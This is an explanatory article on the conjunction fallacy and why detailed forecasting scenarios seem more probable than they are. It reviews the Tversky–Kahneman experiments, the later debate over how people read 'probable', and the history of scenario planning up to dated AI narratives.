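# The conjunction fallacy and overconfidence in detailed forecasting scenarios

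## What a detailed scenario claims and why detail lowers its probability

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. It matters especially for scenarios, the stories of causally linked events that companies, governments and researchers write to think about the future of wars, markets and new technologies. Every event in a scenario has to happen for the scenario to come true, so adding an event can never raise its probability and will usually lower it. However, readers often find the more detailed story easier to believe.

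*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) compares two forecasts for the coming year. One is that a massive flood somewhere in North America will drown more than 1,000 people. The other is that an earthquake in California will cause a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. The first is more likely because it includes the second, as well as floods from other causes, such as a hurricane or a failed dam, that could drown as many people. Yet when the two psychologists gave these forecasts to separate groups of students in 1982, the group given the earthquake version estimated a higher probability.

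### The conjunction rule

The law that settles the question is the conjunction rule: two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. With A for the earthquake, B for the flood and P for probability, the rule is

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The reason is class inclusion. Picture a complete list of the ways next year could go. Some entries on the list contain a deadly flood, and a few of those also contain an earthquake that caused it. Every entry with both events already counts as an entry with the flood, so the pair cannot take up more of the list than the flood does. In algebra, the same reasoning splits the flood into two cases:

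P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

The last term is zero or more, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A and B). The two are equal only if there is no chance of the flood without the earthquake.

This holds even when the events are not independent, that is, when one event changes the chance of the other. Take some invented figures: a 2% chance of a large earthquake, a 30% chance of a deadly flood if the earthquake happens, and a 1% chance of one if it does not. The chance of both an earthquake and a flood is 30% of 2%, or 0.6%. Floods without an earthquake add 1% of 98%, or about 1%, so the total chance of a flood is about 1.6%. An earthquake would therefore raise the chance of a flood from about 1.6% to 30%. Despite this strong causal link, the scenario with both events is less than half as likely as a flood with or without an earthquake. The 30% is a conditional probability, the probability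 of one event given that another has happened, and it is easy to mistake for the probability of the whole scenario.

People can apply the conjunction rule without knowing the true probability of a flood. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities to the same event, and that outside games of chance, probability theory mostly constrains how one person's probabilities relate to each other. One person can put the flood at 1% and another at 10% without either being inconsistent, but someone who puts the flood at 2% and a flood caused by an earthquake at 3% is inconsistent, whatever happens next year. The rule also holds in several rival formal theories of belief, including belief functions and possibility theory, so replacing probability theory with one of these does not avoid it.

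### Stories with many steps

Most scenarios contain far more than two events. The chain rule gives the probability that all of them happen as the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on.

P(E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁ and … and Eₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". No factor can exceed 1, so each new event either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before. The chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. If each step is 90% likely, the chance rises to about 35%. For the whole story to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

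| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps because events in a story tend to make one another more likely. A late step may be improbable on its own yet nearly certain once the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the stand-alone probabilities of such events would give a figure that is far too low.

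Ordinary details such as dates, places, names and amounts also count as steps, because each could turn out otherwise. Some barely lower the scenario's probability. If a river has flooded a city, for example, damage to roads is close to certain, so mentioning it makes little difference. Naming an exact month lowers the probability much more.

The 11% is the probability of the whole story. The ending could also come about in other ways, so its probability is at least 11%. By the same arithmetic, there is an 89% chance that events depart from the story somewhere, although the chance of this happening at any single step is no more than 20%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to miss this. A careful plan that depends on a series of likely steps looks safer than it is, because it can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely.

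### Plausibility, forecasts and overconfidence

Readers rarely do this multiplication. They can much more easily judge whether a story is plausible, meaning how well it fits what they already know and believe. *A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) divides that judgment into two stages. A person first pictures the events, using memory to fill in the links between them, and then checks the picture against past experience. The fit is good when several separate pieces of knowledge support the links, the explanation is simple, and the person doesn't have to invent anything. For example, people easily accept that a balloon landed on a pin and burst, but if the balloon melted instead, they have to imagine that the pin was very hot. In earlier experiments by Connell and Keane, people rated pairs of sentences that suggested a cause as more plausible than pairs in which one event merely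 followed another.

Those were short descriptions of everyday events, very different from a detailed story about the next decade. Connell and Keane also argue that a complicated or speculative addition makes a story less plausible, so detail does not always help. But adding a familiar cause can make a story more plausible while making it less probable. It is more plausible because the cause supplies a link that readers would otherwise have to find themselves, and less probable because it excludes every other way the outcome could have happened.

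Scenario planners have largely built their field on plausibility. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 published definitions of the word and counted the terms in them. After "future", the most common terms were "description", "possible", "plausible" and "story", and neither "probable" nor "likely" was among the 26 most frequent. They synthesized these definitions to describe a scenario as a possible and plausible narrative about outside events, one of a set of meaningfully different alternatives. A forecast, in the ordinary sense, is a judgment of how likely something is, and it doesn't need a narrative. An example is "Inflation will probably stay below 4% next year."

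The line between scenarios and forecasts is not sharp. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, drew on more than 100 of his own scenario projects and was willing to count scenarios as forecasts in a broad sense, since they too are reasoned expectations based on assumptions. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that the field should stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice. Whatever a scenario's author intended, a reader can ask how likely it is, and the chain rule then applies.

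A reader can be overconfident by giving a story too high a probability, such as 50% for the ten-step story whose steps justify 11%. A reader can also give a quantity too narrow a range, such as $70 to $80 for next year's oil price when the evidence supports nothing tighter than $40 to $120. This second error is a case of what Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call excessive precision in one's beliefs. They distinguish it from overestimating one's own performance and from overrating oneself relative to others, neither of which has much to do with scenarios. A story might reduce one kind of overconfidence while increasing the other, as when a vivid account of oil at $200 leads a reader to widen the price range but also to give that account too high a probability.

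The test for both is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them occur, and about 90% of the forecaster's 90% confidence ranges contain the true figure. Calibration can be measured only over many forecasts. The failure of a single detailed scenario is very little evidence of poor judgment, because a scenario with an 11% probability should fail about 89% of the time.

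### Reasons to write an improbable story

Although detail makes a scenario much less likely, one reason to include it is that it carries information. Tversky and Kahneman compare a forecast that inflation will end the year between 6% and 9% with a forecast of 3% to 12%. The wider range is more likely to prove right, but the narrower one may be more useful to someone who has to set a budget. They suggest valuing a statement by how informative it would be if true, weighted by the probability that it is true. By that measure, adding detail can make a statement more valuable even though it becomes less likely. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote a detailed story about AI, similarly said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that there is value in working events out and offering specific hypotheses.

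A scenario can also test whether an outcome is feasible. Someone who doubts that the outcome could happen can read through a detailed path to it and look for a step that fails. If every step is possible given the ones before, the outcome should be assigned some probability, and by the conjunction rule at least as much as the path. A path with no visible fault may still have a hidden one. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios, as well as their use for stimulating the imagination and setting bounds on probabilities. They object to using scenarios as the main way to assess probability.

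Scenarios can also reveal assumptions, which people often do not notice until a story contradicts them. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarize a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the center's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the center linked NASA with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected all three and wrote their own alternatives. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and preferred to assume that the center would keep its dominant position. The scenarios had revealed that belief, and the center later took up the partnership idea. The account comes from one study, led by a researcher with more than three decades inside NASA,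 and has no comparison case, so it cannot show that the center would have stayed the same without the exercise. It does show how a scenario can start a useful debate even when its audience finds it improbable.

### From RAND to dated AI narratives

Scenario writing began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wrote sequences of events that led to nuclear war by different paths. Kahn presented these scenarios as strictly hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities in them, as Millett recounts. The name came from the theatre. In one account cited by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. In 1967 Kahn led an exercise at the Hudson Institute on the world up to the year 2000, and two planners from the oil company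 Royal Dutch Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part. Shell's 1972 scenarios became famous after the oil shock of the following year, because Wack claimed they had allowed the company to foresee it. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based partly on the scenario archives, treats much of this reputation as legend. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using the method, according to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. By then corporate planners had moved from Kahn's sequences of events to descriptions of alternative end states. Writers on AI returned to sequences of events and added dates. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021 and, with a team, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* in 2025. A year later Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026)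 published another dated scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction".

Detail lowers the probability of a dated sequence most, because under the chain rule every month and every event is a further condition. AI scenarios of the 2020s use three devices that might keep readers from mistaking a plausible story for a probable one. Some have probability annotations, which are probabilities attached to the story or to a step in it. Some have branch points, where the author says the story could go more than one way and perhaps writes out two endings. Some include stated uncertainty, such as a range of dates or a warning that the author expects many details to be wrong. A device counters the conjunction fallacy if readers who see it judge the whole story no more probable than its ending alone, while readers of the same story without it judge the whole story more probable.

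## The first experiments on students and professional forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman first tested the conjunction rule in 1974, using descriptions of people. *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes how 184 people in Jerusalem read four short character sketches. Each sketch fitted the stereotype of an occupation but clashed with the stereotype of a political party, or the other way round. People then ranked lists of items, half of which showed the occupation and the party separately, while the rest showed them only in combination, such as a cab driver who belongs to the Labor party. People ranked the combination as more probable than the ill-fitting item alone. Others ranked the same lists by how well each item suited the sketch, and their order was almost identical.

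### The Linda problem

For an English version of the study, the two psychologists invented Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. The three that matter here are that Linda is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is both. The other five are fillers, such as the statement that she teaches in an elementary school. A parallel problem describes Bill, an intelligent but unimaginative man who was good at mathematics. The statements about him include that he is an accountant, that he plays jazz for a hobby, and that he does both.

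Tversky and Kahneman wrote the sketch so that Linda would sound like a feminist and unlike a bank teller. To check this, they asked 88 students at the University of British Columbia how closely she resembled a typical feminist, a typical bank teller and a typical feminist bank teller. As expected, 85% ranked the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. That order is reasonable for resemblance, because a shared feature makes two things more alike, but it is a mistake for probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

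The experiments tested for this mistake in three ways. In an indirect test, one group judges the combination and a separate group judges its parts, so nobody can compare them. In a direct but subtle test, the same person ranks both, but they are scattered among the fillers and nothing draws attention to how they overlap. In a direct and transparent test, the wording or layout makes it obvious that one statement includes the other. Tversky and Kahneman reserve the term "conjunction fallacy" for direct tests and call the same pattern between separate groups a "conjunction error".

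They gave the subtle test to three groups with different amounts of statistical training. The table shows the share of each group that ranked the combination above its less fitting part.

| Training | Linda | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| None (undergraduates) | 89% | 92% |
| One or more statistics courses (graduate and medical students) | 90% | 86% |
| Several advanced courses (doctoral students in decision science) | 85% | 83% |

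The psychologists had expected even untrained students to notice that "bank teller" appeared twice and to apply the conjunction rule. Instead, people who saw both statements ranked them much as separate groups did when each saw only one. Untrained students gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable, in both the direct and indirect tests. The doctoral students did hardly any better, though only 32 of them answered each problem.

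Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they call "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations". They removed the fillers and asked 142 students which of the two statements was more probable, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To make that reading less likely, a new group of 119 rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Another 58 students read an argument for each answer, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65% of them.

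Rewording the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist reduced the error rate to 57%. When students chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10, the rate was 56%. Only statistical training brought it below half. Of 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. Training had made no difference in the subtle test, so Tversky and Kahneman conclude that it leaves the intuition unchanged but helps people see that the conjunction rule determines the answer, provided the overlap is plain.

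The untrained students usually noticed the overlap too, but did not think it settled the question. One accepted the rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." For the 1981 report, Tversky and Kahneman interviewed 36 graduate students who had taken part. More than two thirds said they had ranked the combination higher because it was more similar or typical. On reflection, they agreed that this was wrong. Two maintained that probability need not follow class inclusion, and one claimed to have misread the question. The interviewers admit that they may have nudged people toward the rule, and other psychologists dispute that the answers are errors.

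Later experiments have repeated the result, though not always as strongly. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) reports giving the transparent version to students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The error rate was 58% among students who worked alone for a flat fee, compared with 85% in the original. It was 33% among students promised $4 for the correct answer, and 10% among those promised the same amount who could also discuss the problem in groups of three. The paper concludes that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. But the promise of $4 also revealed that there was a correct answer, which is a hint, so the money may not explain the whole difference. Small changes to the sketch also mattered. When the experimenters deleted the word "single", the error rate was 36% among students who worked alone without the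 $4 incentive.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, ran a larger test with 1,032 people recruited online. Separate groups each estimated how many out of 100 people like Linda fit one description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for people who were both bank tellers and feminists. A second sketch described James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. The experimenters chose the detail "artist" to raise the estimate, but the average was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for people who were both Republicans and artists.

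### Resemblance to a model

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda result by representativeness, which is how well an outcome matches a person's mental model of whatever produces it, such as a person, a coin or the world economy. When people are asked how probable something is, they judge how well it fits the model instead. This often works, because typical things tend to be common. It fails when an outcome is typical but very specific. In an example from the 1981 report, 197.25 pounds is a typical weight for a middle-aged man and under 135 pounds is not, yet far more middle-aged men weigh under 135 pounds than exactly 197.25.

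Two results from the Linda problem support this explanation. One group ranked the eight statements by probability and another ranked them by resemblance, and their average ranks were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. When the experimenters replaced the sketch of Linda with only the words "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller as less probable than either part. So the words "bank teller" and "feminist" do not cause the error without a description of Linda for the added detail to match.

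Resemblance may not explain every such error. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, compared character sketches with a game in which players draw poker chips from bags. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip, while a team of two wins only if both draw blue. If one teammate's bag has the same mix as the single player's, the team cannot be more likely to win. Adults who wrongly favored the team more often also tended to make more errors on the sketches, which suggests a shared cause. Yet when 76 adults had to think aloud, they made fewer errors on the sketches but not in the game. People seem to judge the sketches by a quick impression that they can correct by slowing down, but some of the errors in the game must have another cause.

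Expert knowledge did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors of internal medicine descriptions of patients, including a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. Shortness of breath is typical of that condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the usual and unusual symptoms together as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. The instructions stated that a patient could have several symptoms. Asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had taken a single symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. When the experimenters showed another 24 doctors their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

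Two direct tests were about future events, which makes them closer to forecasting scenarios. In October 1980, 93 people ranked the probability of possible results for the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, if he reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Losing a set did not fit their image of Borg, and adding a victory made the outcome fit better. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the wording, since nearly all of a separate group of 56 students correctly marked which set-by-set results matched each prediction.

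In the 1981 report, Tversky and Kahneman describe asking the same 93 people to rank how likely President Reagan was to do various things that year. Federal support for unwed mothers seemed out of character for him, and a cut in federal support for local governments seemed very much in character. 68% ranked the two together as more probable than the support for unwed mothers alone. A forecaster could likewise make an unlikely event easier to believe, deliberately or not, by pairing it with something everyone expects.

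In one experiment, students bet on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could choose red-green-red-red-red or the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, so it is the better bet. But the longer one's share of greens is closer to what the die should produce, and 65% of those playing for a real $25 chose it. The question did not use the word "probability", and the students were choosing how to win money, so they were not confused about the meaning of "probable". An explanation helped more here than in the Linda problem. When 88 other students read the arguments from inclusion and resemblance, 76% picked the correct one, compared with 35% for Linda.

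### Adding a cause

An added event can also raise judged probability by explaining the outcome, even if it doesn't resemble anything in the description. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., a man chosen at random from a health survey of adult men in British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58% of the students chose it. Nothing about Mr. F. suggests his age, so the students were responding to the connection between age and heart attacks.

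To test this, the experimenters removed the link. They asked a new group to compare the statement that Mr. F. had had a heart attack with the statement that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and Mr. G., another man from the same survey, was over 55. Each part was as probable as before, but Mr. G.'s age had nothing to do with Mr. F.'s heart. The error rate fell to 29%, so the causal or statistical link was responsible for about half the errors. Some of the remaining errors may occur because people average the probabilities of the two parts, which gives too high an answer whenever a likely event accompanies an unlikely one.

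Averaging cannot fully explain the fallacy, however, because an average never exceeds both of the numbers being averaged. In another problem, a student named Peter was preparing for a race, and his best time for the mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. The combined prediction was that he would run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under 4 minutes. Of 96 students, 48% ranked it above both of the separate predictions. A fast second half explains a fast mile, and that connection made the two together seem more likely than either alone.

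Adding a motive can also make a crime seem more likely. In an indirect test, 171 students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a past conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. They ranked four possible findings by likelihood. For half of the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee, and for the other half it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Among students who read the version without the motive, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the finding that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% of those who read the version with the motive. The longer statement excludes killings out of revenge or in self-defense, so fewer students should have ranked it above drug addiction.

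From other problems of this kind, for which they give no figures, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that mentioning a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an action under three conditions:

- The cause is a reasonable explanation of the action.
- The cause seems fairly likely in its own right.
- The cause is not obvious, so people do not think of it as soon as they hear of the action.

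A scenario raises readers' probability estimates the most when it supplies a cause that they find convincing but would not have thought of themselves. If the cause is obvious, people who read only the outcome will think of it anyway, and their estimates will already reflect it.

### Forecasts for 1983

Tversky and Kahneman expected causes to have the same effect in forecasts, and tested this on two groups in 1982. In April, 245 students at the University of British Columbia judged events that might happen the following year. In July, 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul did the same. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. For each pair of forecasts, some participants judged the outcome alone and others judged it with an added event.

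| Judged by | Outcome alone | Outcome with an added event |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Congress participants | The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations: 0.47% |
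| Congress participants | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the n estimates in a group and taking the nth root. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 10%, for example, is 1%, while their ordinary average is about 5%. This keeps a few high answers from dominating the result when most people choose very low ones. The difference was statistically significant in all three pairs. The professionals rated a break in relations as more than three times as probable when the scenario also included the invasion. The effect was smaller for oil, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest this was because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

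They also suggest how the error comes about. When people read "an invasion and a suspension", it is natural for them to ask how likely a suspension would be if there were an invasion. This conditional probability may be quite high, and it may act as an anchor, a starting number that pulls the final estimate toward it, even if people don't mistake it for the answer. Another version of the health survey gave some support to this idea. Students who made the error estimated, on average, that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. If the first group had just answered the wrong question, the two averages should have been about the same.

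The Istanbul result is the most relevant of these to scenario planning because it involved professionals and real political events. However, each forecaster judged only one version of a question, so none of them gave contradictory answers. Someone who had not thought of Poland until reading the question might also have raised their estimate for a suspension if asked about it next. The two groups' estimates together violate the conjunction rule, but this does not show whether the estimate for the scenario was too high or the one for the bare outcome was too low. The response scale was also coarse, with only nine options from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The difference between 0.14% and 0.47% is about one step on that scale, since 0.1% and 0.5% were neighboring options.

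On the other hand, using separate groups may be the right way to study scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman argue that indirect tests may give a more realistic view of everyday reasoning, because people rarely see an event and a more detailed version of it side by side. A planner who reads a scenario about a war in Poland is not usually also asked about a diplomatic break from any cause, so even a statistically trained reader has no contradiction to notice.

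In the 1981 report they had already extended the argument from pairs of events to whole stories. As a scenario gains detail, they write, its probability can only fall, but it may become more representative of how people think the world works and so seem more likely. They call this a main reason for "the unwarranted appeal of detailed scenarios". Their evidence for this was indirect, because every forecast in these experiments was a sentence or two long and joined at most two events. The experiments did not test whether readers of a narrative of many pages would grow more absorbed with each added step or start to have doubts.

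### What reduced the error

Some small changes to a question made the error much less common. Tversky and Kahneman tested them on the health survey, with students who had no statistical training. In the basic version, the students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and then what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), a preprint of the paper, reports average answers of 18% and 30%. In all, 65% of the students gave a higher second estimate than first.

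The experimenters then asked another group to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before estimating the combination. This reduced the error rate to 31%. A different group got the original two questions but had to say how many men in a survey of 100 fitted each description. Their error rate was 25%. A group of 360 given both changes had an error rate of 11%. Counting seems to help because it leads people to picture individual men. Anyone who imagines 18 men with heart attacks can see that there cannot be 30 older men among them.

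The error in the Linda problem was much harder to correct. More than half of the untrained students still made it when given a clear argument, the phrase "whether or not" or the prospect of a bet. Tversky and Kahneman think this is because people picture the two problems differently. "Men over 55" and "men who have had heart attacks" are groups of people, and people can easily see that they overlap. "Bank teller" and "feminist" come across as properties of one woman, and adding a property seems to improve the description. Most scenarios are closer to the Linda problem because they describe one future and add features to it. They seldom prompt the reader to count how many of 100 possible futures contain each event.

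Counting also seems to help less when people see only one version. The students in the health survey answered both questions, so they could notice that their numbers clashed. In the experiment by Chandrashekar and colleagues, people also estimated how many out of 100 fitted a description, but each person judged only one description of Linda, and the estimates were still higher for the combination. The personality sketches differ from the survey in other ways, which might also explain the different results. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that counts would help a reader who sees only the detailed scenario and can't compare it with the bare outcome.

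Of these cues, judging the other event first is the most similar to a probability annotation, because it attaches a number to one part of a story. But people in the health survey had to produce the number themselves. A reader given the author's figure does less work and may not consider the event separately, so the 31% error rate cannot be applied to readers of an annotated scenario.

Tversky and Kahneman state that they constructed their problems to elicit errors and that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common the fallacy is in ordinary life. The 85% error rate on the Linda problem, for example, can't be applied to detailed stories in general. In an experiment in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), 83 people estimated the chances of 12 pairs of everyday weather events in Ireland, and 49% of their answers about both events together broke the conjunction rule. The experimenters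 chose these pairs too, so 49% is not a general rate either, but the result does show that the error is not confined to character sketches.

The rate of conjunction errors can also understate the problem. Tversky and Kahneman regard these errors as an extreme symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate events that are representative or easy to imagine, to underestimate those that are not, or both. A reader can be badly overconfident without breaking the conjunction rule, for example by giving the earlier ten-step story a probability of 50% instead of 11% and its ending a probability of 60%.

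## Whether the effect is an error in reasoning

An answer that breaks the conjunction rule is not always a reasoning error, because the person may have understood the question differently from the experimenter. Tversky and Kahneman accepted this and proposed calling an answer a fallacy if most people who give it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a substantial mistake, not just one about words, and should have known better. People who misunderstood the question tend to insist that they already knew the right answer.

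In one of Tversky and Kahneman's early studies, most people thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. They did not treat this as a clear error, since "teacher" may have suggested someone who teaches in a classroom, much as "animal" often leaves out insects. Their critics think something similar happens in the Linda problem.

### The meaning of "probable"

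Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning, including the conjunction fallacy, do not violate probability theory. One reason is that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, such as how often women like Linda become bank tellers, not to a single case like Linda. But on that view no single war or election has a probability either, so few forecasters could accept it.

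Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, made a different argument, based on the meaning of "probable". In ordinary use, the word can mean plausible, credible or supported by evidence. Listeners choose among such meanings by assuming that a speaker only says what is relevant. If the experimenter meant mathematical probability, the sketch of Linda would be irrelevant, because the conjunction rule puts "bank teller" above "feminist bank teller" whatever Linda is like. A cooperative listener therefore decides that the question is about which statement fits the sketch, and "feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer. A weakness of this argument is that people also had to rank "feminist" against "bank teller", so the sketch was relevant even if the experimenter meant mathematical probability.

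To find out how people understood the word "probability", Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual error. The students then explained the question to an imaginary person who did not know the German word for "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who made the error gave no mathematical paraphrase. But the students had already answered the problem, so they may have been describing how they reached their answer rather than how they had understood the question. Their most common paraphrase, "possibility", also does not justify the answer, because if it is possible that Linda is both a bank teller and a feminist, it must be possible that she is a bank teller.

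Another of their experiments is more persuasive. Some students in Salzburg first judged how typical Linda was of each group, then ranked the same statements by probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that people don't expect to hear the same question twice, so these students would look for another meaning of "probable". Their error rate was 59%, compared with 88% among students who only ranked probabilities. When students also thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made such a difference, and each group had only 22 to 24 students. The results suggest that how students understood "probable" accounts for some of the errors, but most of those who didn't think aloud still made the error after the typicality question.

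### Bets and clearer wording

Bets avoid the ambiguity of "probable" because they pay out according to what happens. In Tversky and Kahneman's tests, betting made the error less common in the Linda problem, but most students still chose the worse bet, the longer sequence, in the dice game. Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest that students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order, which would make the longer sequence the better bet. The chance of two greens and four reds in six rolls is about 8%, while the chance of one green and four reds in five rolls is about 4%. However, the instructions said that the chosen sequence had to appear on successive rolls.

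Later experimenters designed bets to rule out such misreadings. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues used statements in which "and" clearly joined two events. People made the error as often when betting as when judging probability. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson also discouraged people from taking the shorter statement to exclude the added event. They still observed frequent errors and concluded that most people do not spontaneously apply the logic of "and" when assessing chances.

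Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, addressed the same misreading by listing the excluded case as a separate option. A problem in Mascarenhas (2016), in *The role of linguistic interpretation in human failures of reasoning*, illustrates the technique. It asks whether a person chosen at random in Scandinavia, where blond hair and blue eyes are unusually common, is more likely to have blond hair, or blond hair and blue eyes. When "blond hair without blue eyes" is added as a third option, people have little reason to think that "blond hair" excludes blue eyes. This technique has improved the experiments but has not eliminated the effect.

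### Frequencies and the adversarial collaboration

Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that people make fewer errors when they count cases, and Gigerenzer argued that counting could remove the error entirely. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, how many were feminists, and how many were both. None of the 20 students in Munich broke the conjunction rule, and 3 of the 23 in Salzburg did.

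They then tested whether this was because students pictured a group of women or because the question no longer contained the word "probability". When the question asked for a frequency but described only Linda, without saying how many women there were, the error rate was 16%. When it described 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, Linda, was a bank teller, the error rate was 67%. So the wording mattered more than whether students pictured a group.

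In these experiments each participant judged both the combination and its parts, and so could notice a contradiction between the two. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky reported that the effect returned, even when the question asked for frequencies, if separate groups judged "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig replied that "and" can mean "or", as in "we invited friends and colleagues", where most guests are one or the other. In another Munich experiment, with 30 students in each group, the average estimate out of 1,000 women was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". The average estimate was 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", which is harder to misread.

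Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports this adversarial collaboration. The main test used the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which both sides accepted as unambiguous. Hertwig predicted that it would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Each participant saw only one version and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. After the first experiment, each side proposed one more. Hertwig asked for an experiment in which people judged nothing else about Linda. Kahneman asked for one in which they first ranked the description among five others, such as "psychiatric social workers".

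The table gives the average estimates, along with those from the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues.

| Experiment | Other descriptions judged | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Replication (2021) | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

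Kahneman's prediction was right in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Neither had expected the extra descriptions to matter so much. Kahneman suggested that people who judge a single description read its wording closely, while those who judge several compare stereotypes instead. Hertwig pointed out that the extra descriptions had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers and barely changed the one for the unambiguous combination. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people do not always rely on resemblance.

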